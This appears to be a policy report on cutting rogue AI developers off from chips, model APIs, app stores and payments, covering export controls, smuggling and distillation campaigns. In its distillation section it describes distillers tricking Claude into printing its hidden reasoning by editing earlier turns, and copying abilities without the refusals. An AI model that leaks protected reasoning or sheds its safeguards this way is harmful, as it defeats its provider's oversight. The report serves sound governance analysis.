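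### Chips that need a licence to run

An ordinary chip works for whoever has it. Several engineers have proposed chips that would run only with a current licence, so a supplier could cut off an owner by not renewing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number, the licence issuer signs a licence containing that number, and the block checks the signature against a key built into the chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance runs out, the block switches off circuits that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

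Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work had begun in spring 2026, licensed chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 can already count its operations, but its makers designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

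Chips sold before then would have no such lock. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that governments would have to register and manage these older chips. They also expect rival states to fear hidden flaws that let one side disable the other's chips. One remedy would be to fit each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock it if their outputs disagree.

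Congress is considering a more modest requirement. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to report their location and exporters to tell the government about diversions. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Industry groups wrote in September that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful, Roll Call reports.

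One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a trusted server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as new but highly effective. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another country, but it wouldn't stop the chip from working there.

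### How long an installed fleet lasts

Refusing to supply new chips stops a developer's fleet from growing but leaves its existing chips running, so a ban imposed on the day of a breach would not prevent the next dangerous model. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five laboratories above, had enough chips at the end of 2025 to perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is enough for 19 training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

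The chips a developer already owns would wear out slowly. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%, which would leave 62% of the chips working after five years. Other evidence suggests longer lives. According to Goedecke, a software engineer, Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old processors in constant use. Both companies have an interest in convincing investors that their hardware lasts.

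Critics of the industry's accounting argue that chips have a useful life of only two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. Much of this dispute is about profit. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with limited power may do better to replace working chips with ones that earn more per kilowatt. An excluded developer could not buy replacements, so it would keep running chips that its competitors would scrap.

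The excluded developer's larger problem is that competitors keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the excluded developer and a rival start with equal compute, the rival's fleet grows at that rate, and the excluded developer loses 9% of its chips each year. After *t* years, the excluded developer has (0.91 / 2.5)^*t* of its rival's compute.

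A developer cut off from new chips can still train better models every year, even as its stock of chips shrinks, if it keeps up with better training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year.

| Years after the cut-off | Compute compared with the rival's | Effective training power compared with the day of the cut-off |
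|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 13% | 7.5 times |
| 3 | 5% | 20 times |

On these assumptions, the developer falls to a fifth of its rival's compute in about 19 months. If it had been using a tenth of its machines for its largest training run, it could delay the consequences by another 19 months by raising that share to half, though it would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

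The history of chip designs supports a similar estimate. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest models of the day. For the five most recent designs no longer used for this, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. By that measure, a fleet of chips already a year old would have about three years left. But the developers of those models could keep buying the same chip, while a developer that had been cut off could not, so its fleet would probably remain competitive in training for one and a half to three years.

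A developer cut off from new chips could serve users for longer. Investment researchers at Alpine Macro argue, in a note reported by Fortune (2025), that answering users' requests rarely needs the newest hardware and that new software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. Autonomous agents may be an exception. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so older chips are falling behind newer ones faster at this work.

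Denying chips is therefore a much stronger threat to a developer that wants to lead the industry than to one that is content with a dangerous model a few years behind the best.

### American chip controls on China

The largest test of chip denial is the American effort to restrict China's supply. The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply, and China imported nearly $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began requiring licences for it in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports itself.

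In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200, and a January rule let officials approve sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call, so the reopening has so far added much less to China's supply than it could have.

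The Commerce Department tightened policy again in November 2026, when it acted on rented chips and announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). These reversals weaken the controls as a deterrent. A developer has less to fear from a ban if it expects its government to negotiate the ban away within a year or two, particularly if its existing chips can last that long.

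The controls seem to have constrained China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so they would presumably have had a lead even without the controls.

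### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and slightly more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range nearly as wide.

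Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and got a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many vendors were selling restricted chips inside China and how many each sold, and got 700,000. The overlap is reassuring, but both calculations rest on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that outsiders detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and the total at the low end of that range is eight times the total at the high end.

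Customs data offers a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the documented allegations. One concerns people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, and the other concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not all have gone to China. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

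| Case | Alleged scale | Type of route |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, US, 2025 | 400 A100 chips | Front company posing as a property firm |
| Super Micro associates, US, 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Corporate buyer in Southeast Asia |
| Keelung prosecution, Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Employees of chip and server companies |
| Owner of a Californian technology company, US, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | American technology company |

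Most of these allegations have not gone to trial. In the Super Micro case, a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, while a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there. The Taiwanese case produced the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Californian was arrested on October 1 on a three-count indictment (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)).

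Other routes involve less obvious deception. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutes. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). The new exemption for buyers with American headquarters could help such companies, depending on how officials treat their foreign owners.

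Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, where reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so for many buyers the controls have mainly made chips more expensive rather than unobtainable. Large quantities are harder to get. Most of the orders that journalists described were for hundreds of chips or a few thousand, so a developer that needed 32,000 for one training run would have to combine many such orders or find one of the few very large smuggling schemes.

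Enforcement also has little funding. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. This may change, because by late November 2026 many Republicans had joined Democrats in promising stricter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto (Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*).

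### Denying chips to countries outside a treaty

Several proposed treaties would make chip denial a joint policy of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft in November 2025 that aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Members would refuse to export AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members.

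If a non-member pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording that leaves room for sabotage or military force. The paper compares this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

An export ban might not be enough to stop a country that already has chips. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, but 10,000 would take only three days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A country that already had a hidden facility of that size could pass the treaty's limit before anyone noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten think members could track new chips well, because so few factories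 make them, and could halt production as a last resort. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as dangerous training runs become smaller.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on the chips themselves. It combines export controls and limits on chip production with hardware that stops at a set amount of computation or when its licence expires. The paper acknowledges that much of this hardware is not ready. If prevention failed, regulators would seize illicit chips and fine data centres. Both penalties need a government with power over the owner, so they would work inside member countries but not against a developer whose government had refused to join.

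Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what treaty members should do if a non-member obtains chips despite a ban. He imagines a treaty among China and the NATO countries that caps the size of training runs, and assumes that its members cannot directly halt anyone's AI development. A country outside the treaty then acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, which would let them resume larger training runs in time to stay ahead. This uses no force against the non-member, but it gives up the cap that the chip ban was supposed to protect.

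## Withdrawing access to AI models

A ban on new chips takes a year or more to hurt a developer that already has a large stock of them. The owner of an AI model can end a customer's API access in minutes, because every request passes through the owner's servers or those of a cloud partner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut off competitors and whole countries this way. Neither is publicly known to have done so because a customer broke a safety rule while developing its own models. These cases are therefore better evidence of how such a ban would work than of whether anyone would be willing to impose one.

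### What a developer loses

Losing access does the most harm to companies whose products run on another developer's model. If a maker of AI companions sends every message to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, its app stops working when Anthropic closes the account. The company can switch to another developer's model, perhaps within days, but it will have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests, and users may notice that their companion has changed.

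AI developers use other companies' models mainly as assistants for their own staff. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a developer that lost access to all of them would quickly fall behind. But one company can withhold only its own models, and the developer loses only the difference between those models and the best it can still get. Suppose a software project would take 100 days without AI, 50 with the best model and 60 with the next best. Losing the best model would delay the project by ten days, whereas losing every model would delay it by 50. A developer with strong models of its own would lose even less. The loss would be much larger if one company's model could do research that no other model could.

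Developers can also train their own models on the outputs, and a cut-off affects only future work because the provider cannot take back outputs already collected. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The researchers translated the answers and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. A single account could probably collect 5,000 answers without attracting attention.

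The same is true of software that a model has helped to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in place of human engineers to develop guidance software for rockets. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

### How owners keep developers out

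| Measure | What it does | How a developer may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Forbid certain customers and uses | Ignore them and hope not to be caught |
| Regional block | Rejects connections from listed countries | Connect through a server elsewhere |
| Ownership rule | Bars companies under the control of owners in listed countries | Hide the owners |
| Identity check | Confirms who holds an account | Buy access from someone who has passed |
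| Usage monitoring | Looks for forbidden patterns of use | Spread the requests over many accounts |
| Account closure | Ends access under one identity | Open or buy another account |

Most of the disputes have been over terms that protect the model owner's business. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. An owner could add a safety condition, such as requiring any customer that trains a very large model to publish a safety report, and enforce it with the same measures.

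These measures are harder to apply to API customers than to cloud customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that a cloud company can concentrate on a few large clients who commit to long jobs, while a model's owner receives a vast number of small requests, many of them from other software. He rated 20 methods of governing models in use and judged that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial services. But they hold up only against users of low or medium capability, not against a well-funded laboratory.

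Model owners also sell access through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds, and smaller firms offer many models through a single API. A developer that has lost its Anthropic account may therefore try to reach the same model through a reseller, which keeps its own customer records and earns money from each request.

### Cut-offs in 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their access to its API from July 9. It had never officially supported access from China but had not strictly blocked it, and it gave no detailed reason for the change. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free credits to developers who switched to their models. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses through its own cloud. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that some people in China still reach American chatbots through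 VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and that the absence of OpenAI's products encouraged the growth of Chinese ones. Six months after the block, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The block did not prevent competitive Chinese models, though nobody knows how quickly they would have appeared without it.

Anthropic next restricted two American companies. In early June 2025 it withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The motive was plainly commercial. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude and promoted Google's Gemini to its users. Anthropic restored the supply after OpenAI's purchase fell through and Cognition bought Windsurf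 in July.

In early August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing its engineers of using Claude's coding tools in breach of the terms on competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice. OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week, so losing access did it no visible harm, although the model was presumably already finished. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A ban on a rogue developer could include the same exception, since nobody gains if the developer tests its models less.

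In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover who owns a company as well as where it is located. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners headquartered in those countries. The control test matters when ownership runs through several layers. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up, the Chinese company's economic share of the start-up is only 36%, but it can still appoint the management.

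Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic's policy as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI's earlier block was based on a user's location rather than a company's ownership. Anthropic's reasons were mostly geopolitical. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude for military work. Its commercial reason was that they might distil its models and compete with American companies. Like the American rule on remote access to chips, the policy applies regardless of a laboratory's safety record. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which shows that a supplier will sometimes accept a loss to exclude customers.

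### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Several Chinese laboratories kept using American models despite these blocks, mainly for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technique, published by Google researchers in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. An API customer usually sees only one finished answer to each prompt, so it trains the student to make that answer more likely. One answer reveals much less than the full set of probabilities, which is one reason distillers want so many answers.

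Distillation is often legitimate. Laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that most people accept distillation by researchers who aren't building a commercial competitor. The disputes are about companies that distil others' models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are large numbers for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. For comparison, DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced.

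Besides copying Claude's answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gave it a scoring system for training its own models by trial and error. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, so that its models could learn the method as well as the result.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, no more than an ordinary customer might make, so a per-account limit would not have caught them. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times and repeated nearly the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

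Outsiders can't check that attribution, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. But other American laboratories reported similar problems. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare mentions an attack in which someone sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

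Closing accounts did not stop the three laboratories, because they bought access from proxy services that resell Claude and other models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

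Anthropic responded with better detection and stricter checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused, such as education and start-up accounts, but the problem grew. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about nine times the February total. It is also roughly 470 exchanges per account per day, which should be much easier to detect than seven a day.

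Resale may even have made access cheaper. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that American agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations" selling access to the leading models at a fraction of the official price. Smuggled chips, by contrast, sell at a premium. A developer that can buy forbidden access at a discount loses little from the ban, although it has to trust the reseller with its prompts and may lose its accounts without warning.

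### Making outputs harder to copy

An owner that cannot keep distillers out can try to make what they collect less useful. Claude often reasons before it answers, and that reasoning is especially valuable for training. The API returns the reasoning encrypted. The customer sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

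Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy: the API now returns an error unless the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On most of the affected models, this applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, but on the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. On several models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, which makes it harder for a distiller to carry its collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

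The change also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on each reseller to detect the trick. Some honest developers shorten long conversations by rewriting the earlier parts, and they now have to change their software. Distillers can still copy Claude's visible answers or use Claude to grade their own models' work.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI recommended a more aggressive measure in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, advising companies to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. The companies would not tell the customer, because a distiller that knew would switch to another account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI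 firms* objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

Such mistakes could be common. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 99% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about ten innocent accounts will get worse answers for every distiller caught. Customers whose accounts are closed at least know about it and can appeal. Secretly altered answers would also be a poor penalty for breaking a safety rule, because a penalty cannot deter a developer that never notices it.

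The agencies also want companies to share warnings, because distillers divide their requests among several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Anthropic already sends technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and used information from industry partners to confirm some of its February findings. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to do this, and that the agencies did not specify who should organise it or how the law would protect participants. Laboratories could share warnings about a developer's safety breaches in the same way, but they would have less reason to. Each laboratory loses business when a competitor distils its models, whereas the harm from an unsafe model falls mostly on other people.

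### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. They also accused MiniMax of using Claude Code for its own programming, which would mean the ban had failed to deny it a coding assistant as well as training data.

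The advisory is detailed but not always convincing. It lists American models that the agencies say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period had ended. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but they do not explain the dates.

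China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Officials had been a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports, they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific.

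China's defence is right about distillation itself but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Using a false identity to obtain a service that the seller has refused is at least a breach of contract, whatever the buyer does with the service. The American case has a similar gap, because it goes from a breach of contract to a threat to national security with little argument. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on its export blacklist over distillation.

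How much a better ban could achieve depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it. Measures that make copying harder, such as preserved thinking, may eventually provide a test, since the gap should widen if distillation is the main reason it narrowed.

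Even on the American view, an API ban would not stop development. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memorandum that companies relying on distillation will struggle as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, an effective ban would keep these companies behind the leaders but still in business.

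Much of this campaign is about commercial and national advantage, but some of it is about safety. Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies strip out security protocols (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026), and Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The risk is real, since a company can copy Claude's programming skills without copying its refusals. But a distiller could copy the refusals as well, or train its own safeguards afterwards. If safety were the main concern, American companies would ask whether a distilled model had adequate safeguards, and they would object just as strongly to an unsafe model that its developer had trained without their help.

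### Restricted release

An owner that can't reliably remove forbidden customers can instead admit only approved ones. An excluded developer then has to pass an individual review rather than open one of thousands of ordinary accounts. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for disinformation. In 2026 Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations that use it to protect their own systems. OpenAI has a similar scheme for cybersecurity researchers.

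There is some evidence that restricting access makes copying harder. The American agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability to Mythos that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. They do not list Mythos among the models Moonshot distilled, perhaps partly because fewer people could use it and Anthropic could watch them more closely. But restricting access also shuts out honest developers and researchers who lack the right connections.

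The US government has also helped decide who gets access to AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the events of June 2026. At the start of the month, on the day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, the White House published an executive order inviting companies to show their most capable models to the government before anyone else. The scheme is voluntary, and the threshold for inclusion is classified. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

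Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, apparently because it could not easily separate customers by nationality. The government's official reason for the order was national security, specifically a disputed flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' safeguards. That is closer to a safety motive than in any of the earlier cases, but the order penalised customers who had broken no rule. It also came while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which makes the government's motives harder to judge. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

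The order was far more effective than Anthropic's own bans because it removed the service, leaving resellers with nothing to sell. The same method would be hard to use against a single rogue developer without cutting off everyone else. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators access to models under published rules. RUSI also warns that allies who can lose a model overnight will look for alternatives. Some are already building their own models, and Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen.

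## App stores, hosting sites and payments

A developer with its own model and machines still has to reach users and, in most cases, collect their money. Companies that sell AI to the public usually do both through app stores, hosting sites, banks and card networks. Unlike cloud companies, several of these intermediaries have already refused AI products for causing harm, mostly by producing fake sexual images of real people.

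### Review and removal in the app stores

Apple and Google check apps and their updates against published rules. They can reject an update, remove the app or close the developer's account. A removed app normally stays on phones that already have it, but new users can't install it from the store and the developer can't send updates through the store. People can still open the service in a web browser, and most Android phones also accept apps from other sources.

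In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real women and children. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove both the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem. In a letter quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, they warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators also complained that the stores had quickly removed apps used to report immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

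Apple removed neither X nor Grok, but it privately threatened to remove Grok. In a January 30 reply to the senators, Apple said that both apps had broken its rules and that it had demanded a content moderation plan, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple accepted the changes to X but rejected an update to Grok as inadequate, according to a passage quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that Apple approved a later version, although users could easily get around some of xAI's changes. The threat became public only in April, so until then other developers could reasonably have concluded that Apple tolerated sexualized images. Apple had treated Parler more severely, keeping it out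 of the store for months over violent posts.

Store review also misses many forbidden apps. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 "nudify" apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. These apps digitally undress people in photographs, and users had downloaded them more than 705 million times. The apps had earned $117 million, and the stores take up to 30% of such sales, so their share could have been as much as $35 million. Google then removed 31 of the apps, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull nudify apps* (2026). Apple removed 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026).

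In a follow-up that spring, researchers searched both stores for seven obvious terms, such as "nudify" and "undress". About 40% of the apps they found could show women naked or barely dressed. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple removed 15 more apps and Google removed seven after inquiries about the findings. Both companies could remove an app within days of a complaint, but neither was searching its own store thoroughly. Review is harder when the model runs on the developer's server, because the developer can change what the app produces after a store has approved it.

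### What European regulators can demand

European authorities have turned to app stores to reach a foreign developer. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The app disappeared from both app stores in Italy the next day. The Chinese companies behind the app replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, so on January 30 the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

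In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or make its transfers of personal data to China lawful. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required the companies to review the report but let them decide whether to remove the app. This case, like the previous one, was about privacy, but a regulator could use the same method over safety if it had a law to cite. Removing the app would only partly limit access, because DeepSeek also has a website and publishes its models' weights.

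The EU's AI Act is such a law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can order the company behind a risky AI product, such as a chatbot, to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authorities can ban the product from their own market.

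A developer with no European assets might ignore a fine, but Apple and Google have a large European business to protect. EU rules on market surveillance, which also apply to AI systems, let authorities order the removal of an online listing when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. If that fails, authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. These powers are strongest against a product that still depends on its seller, since a recall can't retrieve model weights that have already been published.

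### How a card payment can fail

When a customer buys a subscription by card, the seller passes the card number and price to its own bank (the acquiring bank), usually through a payment processor. The acquiring bank sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank approves, it reserves the money and later transfers it to the acquiring bank. Any company in this chain can stop the sale.

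| Company | How it can refuse | What the seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | Decline payments to a type of seller or to certain acquiring banks | Ask for another card or means of payment |
| Card network | Forbid a type of sale, and fine or expel banks that allow it | Little, because few networks have a comparable reach |
| Seller's bank | Close the seller's account | Find another bank, which takes days or weeks |
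| Payment processor | Stop handling the seller's payments | Find another processor |

The seller's bank has its own reason to be careful, because it has to pay if customers demand refunds and the seller has vanished. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012) that banks therefore often hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller that takes $2 million a month by card could have $1.2 million held back and might lose it along with the account.

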